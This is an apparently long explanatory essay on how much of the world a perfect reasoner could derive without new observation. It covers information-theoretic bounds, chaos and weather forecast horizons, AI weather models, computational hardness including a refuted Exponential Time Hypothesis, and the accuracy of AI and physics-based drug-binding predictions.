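In quantum mechanics, even someone who knew the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe could calculate only probabilities. Murray Gell-Mann used to ask his fellow physicist James Hartle why he wasn't rich if he knew the wave function of the universe. Hartle's answer is that most of the probabilities would be close to 50%, probably including the one for London's FTSE share index rising tomorrow. In *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology*, he adds that the laws and the initial state would not usefully predict even the time of tomorrow's sunrise. A few recent observations of the Earth's position would be enough to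 predict that, although chaos would soon make forecasts unreliable for some other systems.

### How many bits must come from observation?

Hartle's deeper reason why the laws can't imply everything is that they are too short. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at one moment would fill about 10⁸¹ compact discs, whereas the fundamental laws, along with the textbooks needed to explain the symbols, would fit on one.

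This argument has an exact form. Suppose that the shortest description of a fact is n bits long for someone who already has the laws. A reasoner works out the fact from the laws and m bits of observation, using a method that takes c bits to write as a program. Then "run this method on these observations" is itself a description of the fact, about m + c bits long. No description can be shorter than n bits, so, approximately,

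m ≥ n − c.

The speed of the reasoner makes no difference. A long program helps only if it already contains information about the fact, as a language model does if the fact was in its training data.

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi prove more generally, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, that processing data with a fixed program can't increase the information the data contains about something else by more than roughly the length of the program. Adding random guesses can help only by luck, and the chance of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2^−d, which is about one in a million for 20 bits and one in 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

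This limit matters less when a rough answer will do. A quantity that could lie anywhere in a known range takes about 7 bits to specify to within 1% of the range, but 33 bits to ten digits. The limit is also hard to locate, because no general method can calculate n. A short derivation shows that a fact follows from the laws, but failing to find one doesn't show that no derivation exists.

### Constants and genomes

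The Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and every force except gravity, contains numbers that physicists can only measure. Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005), in *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*, count 19 of them, or 26 if neutrinos have mass, plus 5 more to fit observations of the universe as a whole. Baez (2011), in *How Many Fundamental Constants Are There?*, also counts 26, but leaves out one of theirs that experiments can't distinguish from zero and adds the energy density of empty space.

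Many other quantities follow from these few. For example, the energy needed to pull the electron out of a hydrogen atom is approximately

½ × 510,999 × (1/137.036)² ≈ 13.6 electronvolts,

where 510,999 electronvolts is the energy equivalent of the electron's mass and 1/137.036 is the strength of the electromagnetic force. Baez thinks that all other dimensionless constants, apart from those set by the initial conditions, follow in principle from the 26. In practice, calculating some of them might be no easier than simulating the whole universe.

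Writing 26 physical constants to ten digits each would take about 860 bits, and physicists know some of them much less precisely. The complete human genome that Nurk, Koren and colleagues published in 2022 has 3.055 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is up to 6.1 billion bits, about seven million times as many as the constants take. The genome can be compressed somewhat because parts of it repeat.

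A perfect reasoner with the laws of physics and all 26 fundamental constants could work out the chemistry of DNA. It might even foresee that such a molecule could carry hereditary information. But it couldn't derive the human DNA sequence, or conclude that humans exist.

### Frozen accidents

Most of those 6.1 billion bits come from chance events in evolution. Gell-Mann's *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001) uses the term "frozen accidents" for chance events that produce a lot of regularity. Nobody can predict the outcome of such an event, but the outcome may then hold across a large region or for billions of years, so it can look like a law.

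The genetic code may be an example. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or for "stop". If the assignments were independent, the code would contain 64 × log₂ 21 ≈ 281 bits. But two triplets that differ only in having U or C as their last letter always stand for the same amino acid, which reduces the total to about 211 bits.

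*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) compares two explanations of why all organisms share the same genetic code, or nearly the same one. The first is that each amino acid physically fits the triplets of bases that code for it, in which case a perfect reasoner could derive the code from chemistry. The second, the frozen-accident theory, is that the assignments were largely a matter of chance in an early population from which all life descends, and have stayed fixed because changing them now would alter many proteins at once and probably kill the organism. Crick doubted that every amino acid fits its triplets, but still wanted biologists to pursue the idea because they could test it. He admitted that the frozen-accident theory was "too accommodating", since it could loosely explain anything.

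Biologists still have no generally accepted derivation of the individual assignments. But the code is unusually good at limiting the harm from errors, which natural selection might explain. So a perfect reasoner could perhaps derive some of the 211 bits, but nobody knows how many. In Edge's *Plectics*, Gell-Mann says we also don't know how much of biochemistry as a whole follows from physics and how much is historical accident.

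Frozen accidents also reduce the number of measurements needed. Biologists worked out the genetic code mainly from one species of bacterium, and it turned out to hold, with small exceptions, in everything from tobacco to humans.

### Can we build up from the laws?

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't mean being able to reconstruct the world from them. He accepted that everything obeys the same laws, but he thought that large collections of particles behave in new ways and that scientists need new concepts at each level, from particles to chemistry to cells. His best-known example is superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists had the laws they needed to explain it about 30 years before they did.

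Superconductivity was hard to derive, but not impossible, and a better reasoner might have done it in much less than 30 years. But experimenters had already discovered it, so theorists knew what they had to explain.

Anderson's discussion of molecules gives a stronger reason to measure. The laws that govern ordinary matter treat left and right alike. In an ammonia molecule, the nitrogen atom passes back and forth between the hydrogen atoms about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is too large to turn itself inside out like this, so it keeps the handedness it started with. Chemists who make sugar from simple ingredients normally get equal amounts of both kinds, but living things make only one. Which one they make is a single bit of information that we can observe but can't derive from the laws of ordinary matter. One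 of the nuclear forces does distinguish left from right, but according to Gell-Mann, theorists tried for forty years to derive life's handedness from it without success.

### Accidents that were not accidents

Some facts that seem as if they can only be measured could in principle be derived. When Gell-Mann was a student, around 1950, the energy levels of atomic nuclei seemed to need extremely complicated laws to explain them. Physicists now think the levels follow from two simple theories, one of electromagnetism and one of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. But the calculations were still too demanding for the computers of 2001, so physicists had to measure the levels instead.

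The line between facts that can be derived and facts that have to be measured has moved in both directions. Tegmark and colleagues point out that Ptolemy and others tried to explain the planets' roughly circular orbits by fundamental laws. Newton's laws allow many other orbits, so physicists came to treat the shapes as initial conditions, which have to be measured. Astronomers now explain the shapes partly by how planets form.

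Physicists disagree about whether the constants can be derived too. *Cosmic Mnemonics* (2013) reports that most theorists expect them to emerge from a deeper theory with fewer free numbers, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) argues that the number of free constants falls as physics progresses. Quantum mechanics offers some precedent, since it explained the pattern of chemical properties in the periodic table. But the discovery that neutrinos have mass raised the number from 19 to 26. In *Fundamental Constants*, Wilczek (2007) finds a geometric meaning for a few constants, such as the gravitational constant, which measures how strongly spacetime resists bending. A few dozen others have no such interpretation.

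The constants might also vary from place to place. String theory seems to allow a vast number of solutions with different constants, and the early expansion of the universe might have created regions where many of these solutions hold. In that case the fundamental laws would not determine our constants, just as they do not determine the Earth's distance from the Sun. Baez says a theory that yields all 26 constants is, for now, "merely a dream".

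A theory that derived the physical constants would be a great achievement, but it would replace few experiments, because physicists have already measured most of the constants well enough for ordinary purposes. They could test the theory against those measurements, but a match would be strong evidence only if the theory were simple. About 2³³ formulas can be written in 33 bits, which is enough for one of them to match ten digits by luck.

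### Getting contingent facts without a new experiment

Knowing one contingent fact can reveal most of another. According to Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical*, engineers compressed James Watson's genome to 2.5 megabytes, about a three-hundredth of the size of the full sequence. They could do this because they had another person's genome to compare it with, and any two people's genomes are about 99.9% alike. This similarity comes from shared ancestry, which also makes records of known proteins useful for predicting new ones.

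In other cases, somebody has already recorded the fact but nobody has noticed it. Before William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, other astronomers had recorded it as a star. Pierre Charles Le Monnier saw it at least twelve times, including on four consecutive nights, without realising that it was moving. A better analyst could have found the planet in Le Monnier's notes. The information has to come from observation, but existing observations may be enough. This is probably the best reason to expect a lot from better thinking in fields like biology, where researchers have collected far more data than they have carefully analysed.

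A designer can sometimes avoid needing a fact. Soap destroys coronaviruses by breaking up their fatty outer layer, so it works even if nobody has read their genes. Engineers build bridges to carry more than the heaviest likely load because they can't know every lorry that will cross. This approach usually takes more resources, such as extra steel, and still requires some knowledge, such as how heavy lorries get.

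### Sorting a research problem

These exceptions suggest a rule for judging how much of a research problem is contingent:

1. List the facts that a solution depends on, and how precisely it needs each one.
2. Cross out those that follow from known laws, those that existing records contain or reveal, and those that a good design could make irrelevant.
3. Estimate how many bits remain, how hard they are to observe, and how quickly they go out of date.

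Few facts about a battery have to be measured. All lithium atoms of the same isotope are identical, so the voltage that a pair of pure materials can produce follows from the laws and constants of physics, and chemists already calculate it for many materials before making them. The facts that do have to be measured include impurities, tiny cracks and the details of the factory, many of which the manufacturer can control. Once those are fixed, ageing also follows largely from known laws, but the calculation is so large that manufacturers still charge and discharge test cells for months. Better thinking and faster computers could therefore replace many battery experiments.

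A vaccine depends on more contingent facts, some of them much easier to get than others. The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters, or 60,000 bits, which no reasoner could have derived. But scientists in China sequenced it quickly and published it in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days. Earlier research on related viruses had shown which protein to target. Researchers didn't learn how well the vaccine worked until November, from a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Its effectiveness depended on the human immune system, which varies from person to person and is full of evolutionary accidents that nobody has completely recorded.

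Nearly everything about a national economy is contingent, including who owns and owes what, what people want, which taxes they pay and what they expect others to do. Governments and companies record a lot of this, and a better economist could learn more from those records. But the facts change constantly, partly because people respond to policies and forecasts, so even an excellent economist would need a steady supply of new data. Well-designed policies can reduce this need somewhat. Unemployment benefits, for example, automatically pay out more when people lose their jobs, so they support spending even in a recession that nobody predicted.

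## If the laws are known, what still limits prediction?

A reasoner that knows the relevant laws exactly and has measured every fact it needs may still be unable to predict what will happen next week. Its measurements contain small errors, and in some systems these grow until the forecast is useless. The calculation may also take too long to finish before the event happens.

### How quickly a small error grows

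In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures the starting state with an error δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can accept, Δ. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurements extend predictions of a chaotic system only logarithmically. A thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten error-doubling times to the forecast, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a millionfold improvement adds about twenty. This is why Amodei counts chaotic systems among the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

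Pinball is a simple example. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An error the size of an atom, about 0.1 nanometres, becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. That makes the disk about 2.4 cm across, because 5¹² is about 244 million. If we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, and the formula gives:

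| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error is as large as a disk |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |

Predicting one more bounce requires knowing the ball's starting position five times as precisely, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 more bits. The laws don't determine where the ball started, so those bits have to come from measurement.

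Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some abilities have ceilings no intelligence can pass. They imagine a reasoner with unlimited computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. Its instruments have finite precision, forces missing from its model disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add randomness. It can reduce some of these errors, but with only logarithmic returns.

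They also say that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees uncertainty on the scale of atoms, but this overstates the effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the unavoidable quantum uncertainty over one second is only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That would allow us to predict about nine more bounces, for a maximum of only about 21, but draughts or vibrations in the table would spoil the forecast much sooner.

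Heninger and Johnson concede that a reasoner can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often a ball ends up in each part of the table, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is also inherently unpredictable, though they say it is still partly unknown how chaos affects the brain as a whole.

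Their argument is convincing about forecasts of particular events. We still have to work out, separately for each system, how close people's predictions already are to the limit.

### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

The formula sets no absolute limit, because each halving of the error extends the forecast by another doubling time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than the formula implies. A very small error in a weather forecast is often an error about something small, such as part of a cloud, and small things change quickly. The error spreads from small eddies to larger ones, and the early steps take hardly any time.

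In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz modelled, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is proportional to the eddies' size to the power of 2/3. Each halving of the size therefore multiplies the time by 0.63. Suppose, as an illustration, that the last step, to weather systems 1,000 km across, takes five days. By measuring smaller and smaller eddies, a forecaster could then predict at most

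5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days ahead.

Measuring the whole atmosphere's motion to the nearest millimetre instead of the nearest two millimetres would add less than a second.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for such a limit in ICON, a physics-based forecasting model. They ran sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting states, reducing the differences from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. The horizon lengthened steadily, as the formula predicts, until the differences were about a tenth of today's errors. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

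The researchers could run a much finer simulation for only three days, but it showed why the gains shrank. Tiny differences grew fastest around storms and heavy rain, and their energy increased about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Large errors usually double about once a day, and at that rate the energy would have at most doubled in that time.

The length of the horizon is less certain than its existence. Selz and Craig's figure depends on how large an error counts as failure, and all their forecasts started from the same date. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite other physics-based simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the process that creates large storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

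### How AI models learned to forecast the weather

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. That is far less data than once thought necessary. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records.

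That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. A network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes, and it can apply what it learns from one region to another. The records also contain a lot of physics, because meteorologists produce them by combining observations with a physics-based model.

But these networks don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Selz and Craig tested six AI models with the same small disturbances they used in ICON. Pangu-Weather and Aurora behaved as if better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. GraphCast seemed to have a limit of 15 to 17 days, but that limit came from numerical noise, such as rounding errors, and not from storms. The fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM disappeared when the researchers ran the models on ordinary processors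 instead of graphics chips. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four AI models designed to forecast probabilities also reproduce the early growth poorly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this failure to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the idea on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than a network trained on only those variables at longer intervals. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. Forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days in the version with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days in the version with one-hour steps.

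A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail. The network learns the average effect of the small processes without tracking each one, so errors about them can't grow. However, slow error growth in a network doesn't show that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

### Can better starting conditions beat the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how far ahead the weather model GraphCast could forecast from ideal starting conditions. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

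The researchers needed the later weather to find the starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. They argue that the results still show such starting conditions exist, and that large-scale weather is therefore probably predictable for at least 30 days. If they are right, small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

But the adjustments might have corrected mistakes in GraphCast instead of mistakes in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

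A later experiment makes the 30-day result look even weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting conditions, again using the later weather. This improved the ten-day forecast about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, added to a network with 36.7 million, reduced the ten-day error by 71%. If researchers can get similar improvements by changing the model, a good fit to the later weather doesn't show that they have found the true starting state. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit or partly reflects overfitting.

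They also tried keeping a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. This raised Pangu-Weather's average improvement over ten days from 14% to 21%, but GraphCast's improvement from changing the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%. A correction that helps two different models is more likely to be real, though the models may share some errors.

AI models have therefore brought real forecasts closer to the limit, but their results don't show that the limit lies beyond two or three weeks. If it turns out to be 30 days, it was always 30 days, and earlier researchers underestimated it.

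### Calculations without a short cut

Even with perfect measurements, a reasoner would have to do the calculation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by following it step by step. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule determines each new row from the one before.

In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a regular pattern of nested triangles. We can find the colour of any cell in the millionth row without working through the earlier rows, by comparing the digits of two binary numbers that are each at most 20 digits long.

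Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) was black, but not both. The middle column looks random, and the obvious way to find its millionth cell is to work through all the rows before it. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether anyone can find the nth cell in that column in substantially fewer than n steps. Proving that no short cut exists is very hard, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that there is none.

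Computational irreducibility doesn't by itself require more data. A reasoner who knows a cellular automaton's rule and first row already has all the information, and simulating the later rows counts as thinking. But if a natural process runs faster than any computer can simulate it, watching the process may be the fastest way to get the answer.

A process with no exact shortcut may still have a good approximate one. The weather model ICON simulates the weather in steps of 4.5 to 144 seconds, depending on the level of detail, so it needs 600 to 19,200 steps to simulate a day. Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, can predict the weather a day ahead in one step. It loses small details, but forecasters can often do without them.

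### Why quantum systems are expensive to simulate

An exact simulation of many interacting quantum particles can require enormous amounts of memory. If each particle has two possible states, "up" and "down", then two particles have four combinations: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Quantum mechanics assigns a number to every combination, and in general these numbers can't be calculated from separate descriptions of the particles. The simulation therefore has to store 2ⁿ numbers for n particles, and each additional particle doubles the total.

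At 16 bytes per number, storing the numbers for 30 particles takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop computer. Fifty particles take about 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred particles require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A modest-sized molecule can have more than 300 electrons, which is one reason chemists who simulate drugs usually approximate.

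These figures are the storage needed to describe a completely general state in full. The states that chemists care about are often much simpler. In many materials, particles are strongly linked only to their neighbours, and physicists can use this to compress the description. Chemists often estimate a molecule's energy from how densely its electrons are packed at each point in space, without tracking every combination of their positions. This works well for many molecules but poorly for some, especially those whose electrons strongly affect one another's motion.

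A quantum computer could store the state of n two-state particles in n quantum bits, and for most realistic forces it could simulate their motion in a time that does not grow exponentially with n. We would still need to know the starting state, and finding a system's lowest-energy state could remain hard. Most experts believe that ordinary computers cannot match quantum computers at such simulations in general, but no one has proved it.

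### Hardness that nobody has proved

Many other claims that a calculation is hard are also conjectures. Mathematicians have proved that some specially constructed problems have no fast solution. But for most problems people want to solve, the main evidence of difficulty is that nobody has found a fast method, and a better reasoner might find one.

This happened in October 2026 with a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves three of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. An OpenAI model refuted it by finding a method whose running time is roughly

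2^(n log log n / √(log n)),

ignoring constant factors in the exponent. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those arguments no longer work, but the problems might still be hard. The new method also gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

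The method doesn't speed up 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. So the refutation is good evidence that better thinking can overturn beliefs about which problems are hard, but it doesn't give scientists a new shortcut yet.

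It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it were, and the methods were fast in practice, a reasoner could search efficiently for short, fast-running programs that fit its data. This would remove much of the computation needed to search for theories, but it would not make any measurement more precise or distinguish between two theories that fit the data equally well.

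### Asking for a less detailed forecast

One reply to these limits is that people rarely need to know everything about a system. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking individual molecules. A climate scientist can be confident that Paris will be warmer in July than in January without knowing whether it will rain there on 14 July.

Good thinking can help find quantities that are both useful and predictable, but the reasoner usually needs data to check that the details it left out don't matter. A coarse forecast also lacks the details that some decisions require. An insurance company can use the average number of hurricanes per year, but a mayor can't use it to decide when to evacuate.

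### Steering instead of predicting

Another reply is that an intelligent agent can act on the world as well as predict it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the better someone can control an outcome, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Pinball players watch the ball and respond with the flippers, so they don't have to know where it will be 12 bounces later.

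Balancing a stick on its end shows how much feedback can achieve. The stick is unstable and not chaotic, but small errors grow according to the same formula. For a one-metre stick, λ is about 3.8 per second. If a camera measures the tilt to within 0.1 degrees and a tilt of 3 degrees is the most that we can accept, the forecast lasts

ln(3/0.1) / 3.8 ≈ 0.9 seconds.

For a stick balanced on its end to stay up for ten minutes untouched, its initial tilt would have to be no more than about one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the acceptable tilt. A simple controller could keep it up all day using a camera that takes ten pictures a second and a motor that moves the base.

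Feedback replaces prediction with continuing measurement, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data the task requires. Control theorists have proved that a controller needs at least λ/ln 2 bits of measurement per second to keep such a system stable, which is about 5.5 bits per second for the stick. Over ten minutes that adds up to about 3,300 bits, roughly the number needed to specify the starting position to one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Prediction would require all of those bits at the start, from a single measurement of impossible precision, while a controller can collect them a few at a time with a cheap camera.

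Better thinking can still make control much easier. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system on a regular path, because small changes soon have large effects. But this works only if someone can measure the system quickly enough and push it. Nobody can currently steer a hurricane, for example. If a treatment causes harm that appears only after ten years, doctors will learn about it too late to adjust the dose.

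### Choosing something predictable

Designers can often avoid unpredictable behaviour. In a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader says that people should ask a superintelligence for plans that solve their problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would choose plans that don't depend on such predictions. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligent AI could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

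For example, someone who wants a ball to reach a particular place can roll it down a groove instead of bouncing it off a dozen disks. In the groove, friction and the sloping sides make small errors shrink, so λ is negative and a rough measurement is enough. Digital computers work the same way. Each circuit turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1, so errors don't build up over billions of steps.

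Unlike feedback, designing a system to be predictable replaces data with thinking, because a well-designed system needs fewer and less precise measurements. The designer still has to know that the design will behave as intended, which may take a few tests. It is also easier to design a predictable machine than to make a living body or the weather more predictable.

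## How far can drugs be designed from molecular structure?

Drug designers can choose which molecule to put into the human body, even though they can't make the body more predictable. Most drugs work by sticking to a protein and changing what it does. How well a molecule sticks follows from known physics, so a good enough reasoner could in principle work it out without making the molecule.

Structure-based drug design goes roughly like this:

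1. Choose a target, a protein whose activity seems to drive the disease.
2. Obtain its three-dimensional structure, either by experiment (usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein) or by prediction.
3. Propose molecules that might fit into a pocket on the protein.
4. Predict how strongly each one would bind.
5. Make the most promising molecules and test them.
6. Use the results to propose better ones, and repeat until one seems good enough to try in people.

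The HIV protease inhibitors were an early success for drug design based on structure. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to cut its proteins to size. In 1989 researchers published the enzyme's structure, which consists of two identical halves. Chemists at Abbott designed molecules with a matching symmetry, and this work led to ritonavir, which American regulators approved in 1996. Combinations of protease inhibitors and other drugs soon made HIV a manageable infection for many patients. But the chemists could draw on years of work by companies trying to block renin, a similar human enzyme, and biologists had already shown that the virus can't become infectious without its protease.

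### How accurate does a prediction have to be?

Chemists usually state binding affinity as a dissociation constant, K. This is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached, so a lower K means tighter binding. The corresponding energy is

ΔG = RT ln K,

where K is in moles per litre and RT is about 0.593 kcal/mol at room temperature. A tenfold change in affinity is therefore worth only 0.593 × ln 10 ≈ 1.36 kcal/mol, the figure that *Decoding the dark proteome* (2025) uses to convert a computer's predictions into energies. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted affinity by a factor of about 5.4, and an error of 2 kcal/mol by a factor of 29.

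Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, has a K of 4.32 nanomolar, which corresponds to a binding energy of about −11.4 kcal/mol. An error of only 9% in predicting this energy could put K at 0.8 or 23 nanomolar. The energy is also hard to calculate because it is a small difference between large quantities. When the drug enters the pocket, it gains attractions to the protein but loses those to the surrounding water, and both molecules lose some of their freedom to move.

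### Three ways to predict binding

Docking is the quickest of the older methods. A program tries the molecule in many positions in the pocket and scores each with a simple formula, usually while holding the protein nearly rigid. This takes seconds or minutes, but the scores are crude.

Free-energy calculations simulate how the atoms of the protein, drug and water move. The most common kind, free-energy perturbation (FEP), compares two similar molecules, A and B. The computer gradually turns A into B, which no chemist could do, once inside the protein and once in plain water. Then

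B's binding energy − A's binding energy = ΔG(A → B in the protein) − ΔG(A → B in water).

This works because the difference in free energy between two states doesn't depend on the route between them. Typical errors are 1 to 2 kcal/mol. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each prediction takes many hours on a graphics chip and that an expert has to set up the calculation carefully. But FEP works from the protein's structure and formulas for the forces between atoms, without needing a database of past affinity measurements, so it is the closest of these methods to replacing an experiment with thinking alone.

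The third approach is to train a neural network. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how a drug sits in a protein but not how tightly it binds. Boltz-2, an open model that researchers at MIT released in 2025, predicts both. So does IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 but has not released publicly.

The table shows how well the predictions correlate with measured affinities. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are useless for ranking molecules. The figures for IsoDDE and FEP come from Isomorphic's technical report, as summarised in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Pandit and colleagues measured the others and also built STORM, a simple model that doesn't take a protein's structure as input.

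| Method | FEP+4 (87 measurements, 4 proteins) | OpenFE (873 measurements, 39 proteins) | CASP16 (140 measurements, 2 proteins) | New entries in the ChEMBL database (about 15,000 measurements, 278 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP | 0.78 | 0.72 | – | – |
| IsoDDE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |
| Boltz-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| STORM | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Small differences between the first two rows and the others may not mean much, because different people did the tests. No method could score 1, because the measurements contain errors. Gregory Ross and colleagues at the software company Schrödinger reported in 2023 that when two groups measure the same differences in affinity, their results typically disagree by 0.8 to 0.9 kcal/mol. The best methods are therefore not far from the limit on the first two sets. But scores are by far the lowest in the last column, which covers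 the widest range of proteins, so the better results may not hold for proteins in general.

Boltz-2's advantage over docking depends on the test. *ToolMol* (2026) used both on 32 compounds that target c-MET, a protein involved in cancer. Docking scores explained 9% of the variation in binding energy and Boltz-2's predictions explained 42%, but the binding energies came from a free-energy calculation, not laboratory measurements. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) found that Boltz-2 barely beat commercial docking programs on a varied set of ten proteins.

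A simple calculation shows how many tests such correlations can replace. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 designs whose affinities follow a bell curve, and makes only the one with the best predicted affinity. The best of the 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between prediction and measurement is r, the chosen design will on average be r × 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. For r = 0.7 this is 2.3, and a chemist without predictions would have to make and test about 50 designs to find one that good. For r = 0.35 it is 1.1, which would take only about five tests to match.

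### Physics or resemblance?

A trained model could predict binding by learning how atoms attract each other, or by relying on similar molecules in its training data. Both methods would score well on familiar proteins, but only the first would be reliable on an unfamiliar one.

STORM's only inputs are a description of the drug's chemistry and some labels for the protein, such as its family, so it can't use the physics of the pocket. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million measured affinities in less than half an hour on one graphics chip. It did better than Boltz-2 on the new ChEMBL entries and about equally well on the other three sets. It makes a prediction in 18 microseconds, compared with about 45 seconds for Boltz-2.

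In an even simpler test, Pandit and colleagues combined 15 copies of a model that had no information about which protein it was making predictions for. The combination reached a correlation of 0.51 on OpenFE and 0.26 on the ChEMBL entries, not far below Boltz-2's 0.57 and 0.30. This is partly because bigger molecules tend to bind more tightly to almost anything. So a model can achieve a fairly high correlation with very little information about how a particular drug fits a particular protein.

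None of this proves that Boltz-2 works the same way as STORM, but tests that change its input give stronger evidence. The antiviral review reports that Boltz-2's affinity predictions hardly depended on how the drug sat in the pocket, or on changes to the amino acids lining it. A calculation of the forces between drug and protein should be very sensitive to both. Boltz-2 also did poorly on molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick together. For four of six protein targets, its predictions had zero or negative correlation with the measurements, while FEP did better.

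*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that uses only the drug molecule as input, on compounds from four industrial projects. Their predictions agreed only for the protein MMP8, where the public archive of protein structures already contained similar compounds. For factor Xa, a blood-clotting protein, both models identified strong binders, but their predictions differed on the most and least active compounds. For the other two proteins, one of them renin, the predictions did not agree at all. This pattern is what we would expect if both models relied heavily on known examples, though the disagreements don't show which model was wrong.

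STORM's predictions for ALPK1, a protein absent from its training data, had almost no correlation with the measurements. They improved substantially after further training on 80 measured compounds.

### Where did AlphaFold get its knowledge?

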